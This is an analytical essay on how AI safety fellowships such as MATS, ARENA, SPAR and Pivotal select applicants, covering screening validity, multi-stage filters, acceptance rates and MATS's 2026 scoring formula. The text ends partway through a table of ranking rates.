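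Newcomers who are just as able can still be harder to judge, because selectors may not know how to read a CV from an unfamiliar country or profession. Suppose the extra 1,200 applicants are as able as the original ones, but r is 0.3 for them and 0.5 for everyone else, with the same spread of scores in both groups. Doubling the pool then raises mean impact from 2.98 to only 3.02, instead of 3.71. *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (2025) models professors admitting students from two populations, and also finds that admitted students from the population with noisier signals turn out worse on average. *Soft Affirmative Action and Minority Recruitment* (2020) concludes that efforts to draw more minority candidates into a pool may achieve nothing, or do harm, unless recruiters also get better at evaluating them.

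Changing the filter can also change who applies. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2023) models candidates who have a rough idea of how well they fit a job and decide whether to apply. A gatekeeper screens the applicants, and those who pass take a burdensome test. In the model, a more accurate gatekeeper attracts weaker applicants, because people who doubt their fit can expect to be rejected before the test if they are unsuitable. A fellowship that improves its first round might therefore attract weaker applicants, and the calculations above, which hold the pool constant, would then overstate the benefit.

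Research on animal breeding offers some support for recruiting widely. James (1966), in *Selection from one of several populations*, compared choosing foundation animals from the one population the breeder thinks is best with choosing the best animals from each of several populations. He tentatively favoured using several, provided their averages don't differ much compared with the variation within each one. Broad recruitment in AI safety depends on the same condition.

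### Taking an applicant's origin into account

The fall in the average comes from treating equal scores as equal evidence. A selector who knew how able each group was could correct for this. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) models such a selector, who ranks people by their expected quality given both a noisy measurement and what is known about them beforehand. For bell curves with equal spread, the calculation is

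expected ability = r² × measured ability + (1 − r²) × group average,

where measured ability is an unbiased but noisy estimate. When r is 0.9, the individual's own result gets 81 per cent of the weight. When r is 0.5, it gets only 25 per cent, and the other 75 per cent goes to the average of the group.

In the example with r = 0.5, the correct adjustment requires newcomers to score 1.5 standard deviations higher than original applicants. On average, fewer than one of the 1,200 newcomers would get in, and mean impact would stay at 2.98. With r = 0.9, newcomers need to score 0.21 standard deviations higher, and mean impact reaches 5.41. Apart from the resources spent assessing it, a selector who makes the correct adjustment can never lose from a larger pool, because they can always ignore the newcomers.

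The correction is unfair because it rejects some people whose applications are better than those of people it admits, based on how other applicants from the same background tend to perform. It would also defeat much of the purpose of recruiting broadly. The top 1 per cent of the original pool have an average ability 2.67 standard deviations above that pool's mean. A newcomer of that ability has a 45 per cent chance of a place with a single cutoff at r = 0.5, but only a 5 per cent chance with the correction.

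Using these group averages is also hard in practice. A fellowship would need to know the average ability of everyone who applies by each route, but it sees research only from those it admits. Applicants could leave a route off their CV if they knew it counted against them, and many come through more than one route. Better evidence about individuals reduces these problems, because the group average gets less weight as r rises.

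### Strong applicants who are turned away

A larger applicant pool can raise the average ability of fellows while the programme still misses most of the best applicants. If strong applicants are those in the top 5 per cent for ability, the pool of 1,200 contains 60 of them and the equally able pool of 2,400 contains 120. According to Taylor and Russell's tables, at r = 0.5 strong applicants make up 19 per cent of the people admitted when one in ten gets in, and 24 per cent when one in twenty does. The fellowship therefore admits about 23 strong applicants from the smaller pool and 29 from the larger one. Doubling the pool adds about six strong fellows, but the number of strong applicants turned away rises from about 37 to 91.

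With r = 0.9, the programme would admit about 52 of the 60 strong applicants in the smaller pool and 77 of the 120 in the larger one. The larger pool has as many strong applicants as there are places, so perfect selection would admit all 120, and all 43 rejections of strong applicants are errors.

For an applicant whose ability is a standard deviations above the average, the chance of clearing a cutoff z is

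chance of passing = Φ((r × a − z)/√(1 − r²)).

The same applicant at 2.67 could face a gate that passes 36.5 per cent of applicants or one that passes 5.7 per cent, close to the share for which MATS had places in summer 2026.

| Validity (r) | Chance of passing a 36.5% gate | Chance of passing a 5.7% gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.97 |

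At r = 0.5, an applicant as good as the typical member of the top 1 per cent would probably fail the strict gate. A single strict decision based on moderate evidence therefore rejects most of the people the heavy-tails argument is about. If that applicant tried three times, with independent errors each time, the chance of passing at least once would be about 77 per cent. But applicants who submit much the same CV and essay every year will face much the same errors.

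### Why later stages need to make different mistakes

Programmes usually select candidates in stages. *Dynamic screening* (2022) describes the general case, in which selectors get a new noisy estimate of each remaining candidate's value at every stage and advance only those above that stage's threshold. The overall share accepted is fixed in advance. How much the extra stages help depends on how correlated their errors are.

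Suppose two assessments each have validity r, and the correlation between their errors is e. The average of the two scores has a validity of

R = r × √(2/(1 + c)), where c = r² + (1 − r²) × e.

Here c is the correlation between the two scores. If the errors are identical, e and c are both 1 and R equals r, so the second assessment adds nothing. If the errors are independent, two assessments with r = 0.5 give a combined R of 0.63.

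In the fellowship example, that improvement raises mean impact from 2.98 to 3.70 with the original 1,200 applicants. Doubling the pool with equally able people would have almost the same effect, raising the mean to 3.71. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second assessment raises the mean only to 3.27.

Adding stages helps less when their errors overlap. With independent errors, three assessments give a combined validity of 0.71, and 13 would reach 0.9. With an error correlation of 0.5, no number of assessments can raise validity above 0.63, which two independent ones would reach. Three people who read the same CV are likely to be impressed by the same famous university, and they may all miss the same unusual candidate. A work test or a period of supervised research can also be misleading, but usually for other reasons.

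Even when two signals are independent, their combined validity is less than the sum of their separate validities. *Evaluation of Economic Claims* considers an employer who adds an unrelated test with a validity of 0.30 to an existing procedure with a validity of 0.10. It gives the combined validity as 0.33, though the standard formula, √(0.10² + 0.30²), gives 0.32. Nearly all of that comes from the better test, so the employer should judge a new stage by how much it adds to the evidence already available.

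Selectors who use stages as hard gates also lose some information, because an excellent result in the second round can't make up for a narrow failure in the first. With r = 0.5 at every stage and independent errors, the applicant at 2.67 has a 0.39 probability of passing a single gate that admits 5.7 per cent. The probability rises to 0.47 if a first gate passes 36.5 per cent and a second reduces that to 5.7 per cent of the original pool, and to 0.56 if selectors assess everyone twice and rank them by the average. Two gates therefore give about half the improvement of assessing everyone twice, but only a little over a third of applicants need the second assessment, which matters if each one takes a researcher an afternoon.

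Even perfect later stages can't recover applicants whom the first stage rejects. A first stage that passes 36.5 per cent of all applicants would reject 13 per cent of those at this level, or 32 per cent if its validity were 0.3. So the cheapest and least accurate stage should usually be the most lenient.

The kind of error a test makes also matters, and r doesn't measure it. Allred constructed two imaginary tests, both with a validity of 0.65. On the first, people with high scores always did well, but those with low scores ranged from very bad to very good. On the second, low scores reliably predicted poor performance, while high scores were less informative. The second test is better for a first stage because it rejects few people who would have succeeded. Allred notes that the first pattern can arise when an aptitude test partly measures prior experience. Experienced people do well on the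 test and on the job, but some of those who fail the test would have learned the work once they started. An early stage that relies on publications and familiar credentials could easily reject capable beginners in the same way, even though broad recruitment is meant to find them.

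## How selective are the programmes at each level?

The available figures don't clearly show that acceptance rates fall from the introductory courses to the top fellowships, as they ought to if the cheapest and least accurate stage should be the most lenient. The data have large gaps, and the programmes that report numbers count different things.

The field has no agreed ranking of the programmes either. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts BlueDot and ML4Good at the bottom, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program at the top, and ARENA, SPAR, AI Safety Camp, Pivotal, LASR and ERA in between. (LASR and ERA are research fellowships in London and Cambridge.) The author chose these placements with help from the AI model Claude and admits that they are debatable. One commenter objected to putting SPAR and AI Safety Camp on the same level as ERA, because the first two are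 part-time and unpaid.

Most of the numbers below come from the organisers. ARENA reported on its eighth round, Kairos on SPAR, which it runs, and Pivotal Research on its own fellowship. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives the size of that cohort. The hours for SPAR come from SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, and the value of a Pivotal place comes from worked examples in Pivotal's post *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* The lengths for LASR, ERA and Anthropic Fellows come from the *Programs Directory*, a third-party list that advises readers never to rely on second-hand summaries, including its own. The acceptance rate for AI Safety Camp is one person's recollection, in a comment on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. A dash marks a missing figure.

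| Programme | Round | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate | Length | Pay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot | 2026 courses | – | – | – | 25–30 hours, over 5–6 days or weeks | unpaid, free to take | BlueDot Impact |
| ML4Good | – | – | – | – | about a week | – | *Roadmap* |
| ARENA | May–June 2026 | 571 | 27 (30 offers) | 5% | 5 weeks | housing | ARENA |
| SPAR | latest in 2026 | 6,000 | over 500 expected | at least 8% | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | unpaid | Kairos |
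| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | – | – | 80%, from memory | now about 3 months, part-time | unpaid | Arb Research (comment) |
| Pivotal | June–August 2026 | – | about 25 | typically 3% | 9 weeks | valued at £7,500, or £9,500 for senior fellows | Pivotal Research |
| LASR | – | – | – | – | 13 weeks | – | *Programs Directory* |
| ERA | – | – | – | – | a summer | – | *Programs Directory* |
| MATS | June–August 2026 | 2,203 | 120 (126 offers) | 5.7% | 12 weeks | $15,000, housing, meals and travel | MATS |
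| Anthropic Fellows | – | – | – | – | 4 months | paid | *Programs Directory* |

ARENA, a skills course, is about as hard to get into as MATS. It had 571 applicants even though it advertises in fairly narrow channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board and its own mailing list. Many participants are not beginners. Of the 26 who finished, twelve had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety, some of them on other fellowships. People also move between the more advanced programmes in unexpected directions. One researcher listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* had already completed both LASR and MATS.

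A single round can have several acceptance rates. ARENA says in one place that it made 30 offers and in another that it selected 35 people, eight of whom couldn't attend. Both statements could be true if it made five more offers after people withdrew. The rate is 4.7 per cent counting the 27 people who started, 5.3 per cent counting the 30 offers, and 6.1 per cent counting the 35 people selected.

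Pivotal estimates that programmes like its own accept between 1 and 5 per cent of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 literature review on hiring in the field, says that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent, citing its author's unpublished research. None of the rates in the table is that low. The review also projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026, which would require about 67,000 to 83,000 applications if every programme accepted 3 per cent. Both claims could be true, because many small programmes may be extremely selective while bigger ones such as SPAR train a large share of fellows.

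BlueDot Impact's totals for people trained don't show how selective its courses are. It has claimed to have trained over 5,000 professionals since 2022, and elsewhere more than 10,000 people over the same period. These are probably the same running total at two dates, since the smaller number appears beside $35 million raised and the larger beside $71 million. BlueDot doesn't define "trained" in either place, so the total might include people who dropped out, or count someone twice who took two courses.

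### MATS from 2022 to 2026

MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7 per cent among applicants who completed every stage. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant to the next cohort reports having heard that its acceptance rate was 8 per cent. In summer 2026 the rate was 5.7 per cent.

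MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts completed applications.

| Cohort | Season | Completed applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0 | summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| 7.0 | winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| 8.0 | summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| 9.0 | winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| 10.0 | summer 2026 | 2,210 |

The last number includes seven duplicates, which MATS (2026) removed to reach 2,203. Winter cohorts draw fewer applicants, so we compare only summer cohorts. Summer applications rose by 23 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026.

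It's unclear whether MATS became harder to enter between the summers of 2025 and 2026. The 2026 acceptance rate of 5.7 per cent falls between the two rates given for 2025, 7 per cent and 4.3 per cent. MATS lists 1,454 applicants for 2025 and 2,210 for 2026 in the same series, which suggests that 7 per cent is the right comparison. But only 804 of the 2026 applicants got as far as applying to particular streams, so the 2,203 can't all have completed every stage. If the 7 per cent refers to the 1,454 applicants, the 4.3 per cent must refer to about 2,370, and the number of first-stage applicants may have fallen slightly in 2026 instead of growing by half.

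The work needed to count as an applicant had also changed. The winter applicant spent four hours on the general form and 13 on questions from individual streams before taking a coding test. In summer 2026 MATS asked for stream applications only from people who had passed the earlier stages. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, written by someone who got into the autumn 2026 cohort, reports about two hours on the first form and 35 to 40 hours on the whole process. So some of the rise from 1,296 to 2,210 may have come from people who would not have applied if they had to spend 13 hours on stream questions first.

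MATS concludes that its applicants are slowly becoming less formally credentialed, but its figures show the opposite for the first four cohorts. The share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44 to 35 per cent, and the share with doctorates rose from 20 to 28 per cent. The doctorate share then fell to 8 per cent in summer 2026. Missing answers could explain much of that drop, because that year's four education categories add up to only 75 per cent, compared with 98 per cent or more before.

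MATS has since opened applications for two more cohorts, in autumn 2026 and winter 2027, but application totals aren't available. With the autumn cohort, it moved to three fellowships a year, which adds places and lets rejected applicants reapply sooner. MATS will pay winter fellows $6,400 a month, up from about $5,400 in summer 2026. Higher pay should attract more applicants, including some who care less about AI safety.

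### Why a low rate is weak evidence of quality

Suppose a fellowship admits 60 of 1,000 applicants. It then shortens its application form, and another 1,000 people apply, all clearly unqualified. The acceptance rate falls from 6 to 3 per cent, but the same 60 people get in.

Long shots like these can be perfectly sensible applications. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* provides a calculator for deciding whether to apply, which works roughly like this:

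expected value = p × (value of the fellowship − income given up) + value of information − cost of applying,

where p is the chance of getting in. One example is an undergraduate who would get £7,500 from the fellowship, puts another £8,000 on its less tangible benefits and would give up £3,000 of part-time earnings. Applying takes four hours, worth £20 each, and the post adds £10 for what the applicant learns. The student breaks even at

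p = (80 − 10)/12,500, or 0.56 per cent.

Pivotal Research has since cut its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. If the whole application takes an hour and a half, the student breaks even with a 0.16 per cent chance of acceptance. Pivotal also offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it accepts. Shorter forms and referral payments make sense for a programme that doesn't want to miss anyone, but they also lower the acceptance rate, even if they bring in no better applicants.

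Something similar seems to have happened at SPAR. Kairos reports that applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many more applications seem to be of lower quality, although the number of good ones also rose, more slowly. If the number of places had stayed the same, SPAR's acceptance rate would have fallen by 60 per cent, but competition from strong applicants would have increased by much less than that fall suggests.

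A growing pool can make selection worse. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that reviewers have very little time per application when a programme receives thousands. In the earlier example of a fellowship with 120 places, doubling the pool from 1,200 to 2,400 equally able people raised the fellows' average impact if validity stayed at 0.5. If rushed reviewing cut validity to 0.3, the average would fall from 2.98 to 2.32 times that of an ordinary applicant, even though the acceptance rate would halve.

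High acceptance rates don't show low quality either. The commenter who recalled that AI Safety Camp accepted 80 per cent of applicants in 2018 thought this was possible only because nearly everyone who applied then was serious. At Pivotal, the acceptance rate has been a poor guide to changes in quality. The programme grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and the post's author guesses that acceptance rates across the field stayed roughly level over two years because capacity grew along with interest. The author thinks the best fellows probably became more exceptional, while the last person admitted was about as good as before.

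*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that some programmes also accept fewer people than they have room for, so their low acceptance rates can't be due to a lack of places. Either few applicants meet the standard or reviewers fail to recognise those who do, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show which.

Repeat applicants also lower the rate, because the same person is counted each time they apply. Of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS, 567 had applied before and 1,633 had not. If the same number of new people applied every time and MATS always made 126 offers, the share of people who eventually got one would be 126/1,633, or 7.7 per cent, instead of 5.7. This is only a rough illustration, because MATS has been growing. MATS found that returning applicants did better than first-timers, with 15.2 per cent making it onto at least one stream's ranked list, compared with 6.2 per cent.

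### From a programme's rate to a person's chance

Many people apply to several programmes at once, and each extra application can take little work. The winter applicant to MATS recommends spending time on its general form because most other fellowships' forms have similar questions, so applicants can reuse their answers. If many programmes each accept 3 per cent of applicants, a person's chance of getting into at least one may therefore be much higher than 3 per cent, or only slightly higher.

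Imagine ten fellowships, each of which makes 30 offers and receives 1,000 applications. Each can truthfully report a rate of 3 per cent.

| Who applies | Share of people who get at least one offer |
| --- | --- |
| A different 1,000 people at each fellowship | 3% |
| The same 1,000 people, and no one gets two offers | 30% |
| The same 1,000 people, each with an independent 3% chance every time | 26% |
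| The same 1,000 people, of whom 60 have an even chance every time and the rest have none | 6% |

Adding the ten rates gives the right answer only in the second row, and multiplying the ten chances of rejection, 0.97 each, works only in the third. The last row is closest to what a commenter on Pivotal's post expected, which was that a few applicants have a very good chance and most have almost none, so the average rate doesn't describe any applicant's chances. The 60 strong people would hold about five offers each but could accept only one, so 240 of the 300 places would stay empty unless the fellowships admitted people they had first rejected.

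SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, 13 per cent of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, as did 20 per cent of those who applied to three to five and 33 per cent of those who applied to six to ten. If every application had the same independent chance of success, and people sent the middle number in each range, a 13 per cent success rate in the first group would imply about 31 per cent in the second and 52 per cent in the third. The actual figures are well below that, perhaps because mentors tend to agree about who is weak, or because people write worse applications when they send more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the gap nearly disappears if most of the first group sent two applications and most of the third sent six.

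An applicant's chances also depend heavily on the choice of project. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. The acceptance rates above are all higher than the roughly 8 per cent that Kairos's latest numbers imply. Competition has grown since those earlier rounds, but Kairos may also be counting applications to projects instead of people, in which case the chance per person is higher than 8 per cent.

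*My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* is a first-person account by an applicant who was rejected by two other fellowships, Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship, and by eight of the nine MATS streams they applied to. The ninth, OpenAI's safety team, accepted them. Anyone who saw only the ten rejections might reasonably have concluded that the applicant had no chance.

The acceptance rates also can't be multiplied to estimate the chance of completing the whole sequence. ARENA's 5 per cent, SPAR's 8 and MATS's 5.7 multiply to about one in 4,000, but that would be the chance only if everyone had to pass through all three programmes and success at one made no difference at the next. Most fellows in Clay's data had no earlier fellowship on their profiles, and the person OpenAI's stream accepted had no AI safety or machine-learning experience on their CV. People who do go through ARENA or SPAR should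 have a better chance at MATS than the average applicant.

Programmes would have to match their applicant lists and count each person once to find out what share of applicants get into at least one programme. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a shared database of participants and job applicants who choose to be listed. It could eventually make that count possible, but only for those people.

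## How does MATS narrow thousands of applicants to about 120 fellows?

MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers. A language model first screened out the weakest applications. Language models then scored the rest against a rubric, and mentors ranked the applicants they wanted from those who advanced. In earlier cohorts, each stream (a mentor or group of mentors supervising their own fellows) did most of the reviewing itself.

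Most of the detail comes from a website of 31 analyses of how MATS selects fellows, dated 10 May 2026. The analyses are unsigned and hosted outside MATS's web domain, and MATS doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed or linked to them. They are probably an internal document, though, because whoever wrote them had access to applicants' records, mentions a colleague by first name and recommends changes for the next cohort. An AI model probably did some of the work, since the analyses refer to a file called CLAUDE.md, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant.

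MATS's own page for the cohort confirms the planned size and the general outline of the process. The counts, the scoring formula, and the figures for returning applicants and applications per cohort come only from the analysis site.

### Where applicants drop out

The general application took most people one to two hours, according to MATS. Applicants described their background and motivation, ranked a list of AI risks by priority, and chose one or more research tracks. The empirical track drew 1,683 applicants, theory 687, policy and strategy 445, technical governance 373, and compute infrastructure 277. MATS used a language model to reject 212 people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard and to suggest streams that might suit each applicant.

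The remaining 1,991 people were scored in the second stage, and 804 went on to the streams. The streams engaged with 519 of them by inviting them to an interview or work test, sending them a take-home exercise or simply ranking them. Of these, 189 were on at least one stream's ranked list. MATS made offers to 126 of those and placed the other 63 on a waiting list. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the full sequence.

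| Point reached | People | Share of all applicants | Share of the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Engaged by a stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by a stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The scoring stage removed 1,187 people, or 57 per cent of everyone who didn't get an offer. The streams cut a larger share of the people who reached them, ranking fewer than one in four, but they had fewer people to reject. The first screen is lenient, as a low-effort, inaccurate stage should be. The scoring stage is harder to defend on those grounds, because it removes most of the remaining applicants before any stream has reviewed them.

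The site gives inconsistent figures for how many people reached the streams. Its standard description of the process gives about 600, which may refer only to the empirical track, where 638 people got that far. *Stream–applicant matching*, another of the analyses, counts 1,059 people who applied to streams. If that figure is right, the scoring stage removed 932 people and the streams did not rank 870, so scoring would still have removed the most people, though only slightly more than the streams did.

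### The scoring formula

On the empirical track, applicants received scores for research skills, machine-learning engineering, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills. The formula combines them into a composite score between 0 and 4:

composite = 0.50 × m × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

technical = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software + 0.20 × mathematics

The multiplier m depends on how closely an applicant's experience matches the streams they are interested in. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for experience in an adjacent area and 0.60 for distant experience.

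For example, an applicant might score 3 for research, 2 for ML engineering, 3 for software, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Their technical score is 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7, which contributes 0.945 to the composite. Soft skills contribute another 0.45, and the rest of the composite depends on relevance.

| Relevance of experience | Contribution from research | Composite score |
| --- | --- | --- |
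| Direct | 1.50 | 2.90 |
| Adjacent | 1.275 | 2.67 |
| Distant | 0.90 | 2.30 |

The difference between direct and distant experience is 0.60 points. Empirical applicants who reached the streams averaged 2.46 and those rejected at the scoring stage averaged 1.78, so relevance alone can change an applicant's score by nearly as much as the 0.68-point gap between the two groups.

MATS chose the weights by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* instead fits them with a statistical model that predicts which of 480 applicants the streams ranked. Research gets 57 per cent of the weight, mathematics 23, software 15, soft skills 5 and ML engineering none. The new weights predict rankings only slightly better, raising the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, with wide margins of error. The zero for ML engineering is odd because the skill makes up half of the technical score. It doesn't show that the skill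 is useless, because all 480 people had already reached the streams. Those with weak engineering skills probably needed other strengths to get that far, which would hide some of the skill's value.

*Does the policy/governance rubric work?* explains that policy and governance applicants had a different rubric. It replaced technical skill with analytical communication and applied two multipliers to research, one for policy relevance and one for technical relevance. No stream ranked any of the 91 policy and governance applicants with low research scores.

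### What happens to outsiders

MATS welcomed "talented applicants that traditional pipelines may overlook" in its announcement of the summer cohort, but the relevance multiplier works against some of them. It multiplies the research score, so applicants with higher research scores lose more points. An applicant with distant experience loses 0.2 points if their research score is 1 and 0.8 points if it is 4. Even with a perfect research score, an applicant with distant experience gets less credit for research (1.20) than an applicant with direct experience who scores 3 (1.50). The applicant in the example would need top marks for everything else to make up for distant experience.

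One reason to reward relevance is that a 12-week fellowship leaves little time to learn a new subject. Another is that skill in one kind of research may not carry over to a different kind. *Are the composite weights right?* also tested other multipliers and found that none improved the AUC by more than about 0.01.

This is weak evidence that the penalty is fair. The test measures whether the score agrees with the streams' choices, so if mentors favour familiar backgrounds, a formula that does the same will look accurate. It also covers only people who reached the streams, which excludes the outsiders whom the formula rejected. MATS's multiplier is less crude than the group adjustment in the earlier calculations, because graders judge each person's experience instead of assigning a group average, but it could also exclude strong newcomers.

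Nobody has published success rates by relevance, so the effect on outsiders has to be inferred. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 250 applicants had a referee at an AI safety organisation. Streams ranked 19.6 per cent of them and 7.2 per cent of everyone else. Even so, 140 of the 189 ranked applicants had no such referee. Many of those 140 may have had other connections to the field, so they can't all be counted as outsiders.

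People who have applied to MATS before also tend to do better. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, mentors ranked 25.9 per cent of returning applicants and 14.6 per cent of first-timers, though the two groups had almost the same average composite score (2.51 and 2.44). *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* plays down this gap because it is narrower than the gap among all applicants, but it is still large. Returning applicants may have improved in ways the score misses, or they may know better what mentors want to hear.

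Other kinds of involvement seem to matter less. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted the types of AI safety activity that applicants listed, such as courses and research programmes. The count predicted ranking barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.525. Agreement with the field's priorities was more strongly associated with being ranked. MATS compared each applicant's ordering of AI risks with a reference ordering, and streams ranked 15.1 per cent of the fifth who came closest to it, against 3.8 per cent of the fifth furthest from it. The composite formula doesn't include this comparison, so applicants who agreed may have been better prepared in other respects.

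### Applicants who advanced without the required score

A few people reached the streams without clearing the composite cutoff. MATS advanced 14 of them because they scored in the top 10 per cent on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, and streams ranked five of these 14. Streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced normally. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* concludes from this comparison that the exception clearly added value.

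The comparison is poor. The 14 low scorers had an average composite of 0.06 out of 4, so they can't have advanced on a competitive empirical score and may have got through on another track. The coding group averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for all empirical applicants who reached the streams. They look more like strong applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff than weak ones who got through because of the coding test.

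A better comparison for the coding group is all 791 empirical applicants in the same analysis, of whom streams ranked 19 per cent. Streams ranked five of the 14 people in the coding group, or 36 per cent. This is encouraging but could easily be luck, because 14 people with a 19 per cent chance each would produce at least five successes about one time in ten.

A larger exception covered 133 people whom a language model had recommended for particular streams. Streams ranked 22 of them, including nine of the 15 whom MATS advanced only for Neel Nanda, who runs his own trial phase. If nobody qualified under both exceptions, 147 people advanced through the two exceptions and streams ranked 27 of them. That is 18 per cent, almost the same rate as for people who advanced on their composite score. Without Nanda's group, the rate falls to 14 per cent.

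So the composite alone would have missed nearly a fifth of the empirical applicants whom mentors eventually wanted. According to the analysis, no stream ranked any of the other 892 people rejected at the scoring stage, but this isn't evidence about their quality, because almost none of them reached a stream's review.

*How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends that MATS set a fixed floor for the next cohort, rejecting anyone whose composite falls below about the 30th to 40th percentile of the people who had reached the streams, on the grounds that almost nobody below that level had a real chance. Its own figures contradict this. Mentors ranked 33 of the 235 people in the bottom 40% and 97 of the 340 above them, so a floor at the 40th percentile would have excluded a quarter of the people they ranked. Some of the 33 probably advanced through an exception, but a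 fixed floor would have excluded them too.

### How the streams choose

Mentors can set their own questions, interviews and work tests, and they don't have to follow the composite score. Many empirical streams used a research-taste test, in which applicants assess a hypothetical research direction. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 people took the test, and streams ranked 47 per cent of those who exceeded expectations and 12 per cent of those who fell below them.

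Among the people who took the test, test results and the composite were almost uncorrelated (0.03). This could mean that the two make different mistakes, which would be promising, or that one of them is mostly noise. Both predicted the streams' rankings about equally well, which is evidence against the noise explanation, though mentors who had seen the test results may have relied on them when ranking.

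*How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the order in which 25 streams ranked their applicants with the order of the applicants' composite scores. The correlation ranges from −0.60 to 0.88. Chance alone would produce about as much variation, because 18 of the 25 streams ranked fewer than ten people, so the range is weak evidence that mentors disagree strongly about what makes a good applicant. The correlations average only 0.15, so the composite is a poor predictor of which applicants a stream wants most among those it wants.

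Applicants could apply to as many streams as they liked. Streams ranked 5.5 per cent of those who applied to one or two and 29.5 per cent of those who applied to 16 to 20. *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* attributes this mainly to stronger applicants applying more widely. Its statistical model doesn't support that, because the number of streams has a larger coefficient (0.28) than the composite (0.19). Applying widely may well help, if only because each extra stream gives another mentor the chance to say yes.

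Applicants also ranked the streams. Of the 108 people who had accepted offers by the time of the analysis, 40 joined their first choice and 66 (61 per cent) joined one of their top three. The site's summary gives 73 per cent, apparently because it leaves out 18 people who joined a stream they hadn't ranked.

### Changes for autumn 2026 and winter 2027

MATS changed the second stage for the next two cohorts. For autumn 2026, it added standardised assessments in some tracks before applicants chose their streams. Opportunities for Youth's *MATS Research Fellowship 2026* (2026), a third-party listing, describes tests of research taste and technical implementation for empirical applicants and an analytical writing test for policy and governance applicants. MATS also opened tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations and building the field.

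For winter 2027, MATS added a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning to the general application. Applicants to the empirical track who pass the first stage take one or two more assessments, and the coding test takes three to five hours. Only those who do well enough can apply to streams. Applicants to every other track go straight to choosing streams, so MATS seems to have dropped the policy writing test. Mentors review applications in October and early November, and a matching process combines their rankings with the applicants' own. Each successful applicant gets a single offer, even if mentors in several streams want them, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

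In summer 2026 the research-taste test came after the scoring stage, and only some streams used it. Moving tests ahead of stream applications lets empirical applicants show what they can do before a mentor sees their CV. This should help outsiders if MATS gives the results enough weight. MATS's application page doesn't mention the composite formula or the relevance multiplier, so it isn't clear whether MATS still uses either. The analysis site had recommended giving CodeSignal less weight because its results didn't predict how mentors later rated fellows. MATS still has a coding test, though it may be a different one.

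More testing also creates more opportunities to cheat. MATS bans applicants from using language models to write any part of their application unless a form or test explicitly allows it. In summer 2026 MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI on the research-taste test. They scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 64.4 average for applicants who exceeded expectations, and streams ranked three of the flagged applicants. MATS also ran written answers through an AI-text detector. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that the detector flagged at least one answer from 37 per cent of the applicants checked, but warns that such detectors can wrongly flag people who only used AI to edit their English.

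## Do the filters pick people who go on to do good research?

Mentors' rankings decide who gets into MATS. Comparing a filter's results with those rankings shows only whether it predicts whom mentors choose. The case for strict later stages depends on the people MATS admits doing better research than the people it rejects would have done, which is harder to establish. MATS has plenty of data on mentors' choices, much less on how fellows perform, and almost none on how rejected applicants would have performed.

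### Predicting whom mentors choose

For the empirical track in summer 2026, MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite score had an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants but 0.68 among the 791 who reached the streams. An AUC of 0.82 means that 82 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher composite score than a randomly chosen one whom no stream ranked.

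The difference comes from the 892 people who never reached a stream. They make up most of the 1,536 applicants whom no stream ranked, and the two AUCs together imply that ranked applicants outscored them about 93 per cent of the time:

0.82 ≈ (892/1,536) × 0.93 + (644/1,536) × 0.68.

The 93 per cent figure is largely circular, because low composite scores kept most of these people from being reviewed. The 0.68 figure is a fairer test, as MATS acknowledges. It may still understate how well the composite would do if streams reviewed everybody, because the gate had already removed many low scorers.

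The numbers below come from MATS's rates for each fifth of the empirical pool.

| Composite score | Reached the streams | Ranked by a stream | Share of those reaching the streams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second fifth | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 194 | 28 | 14% |
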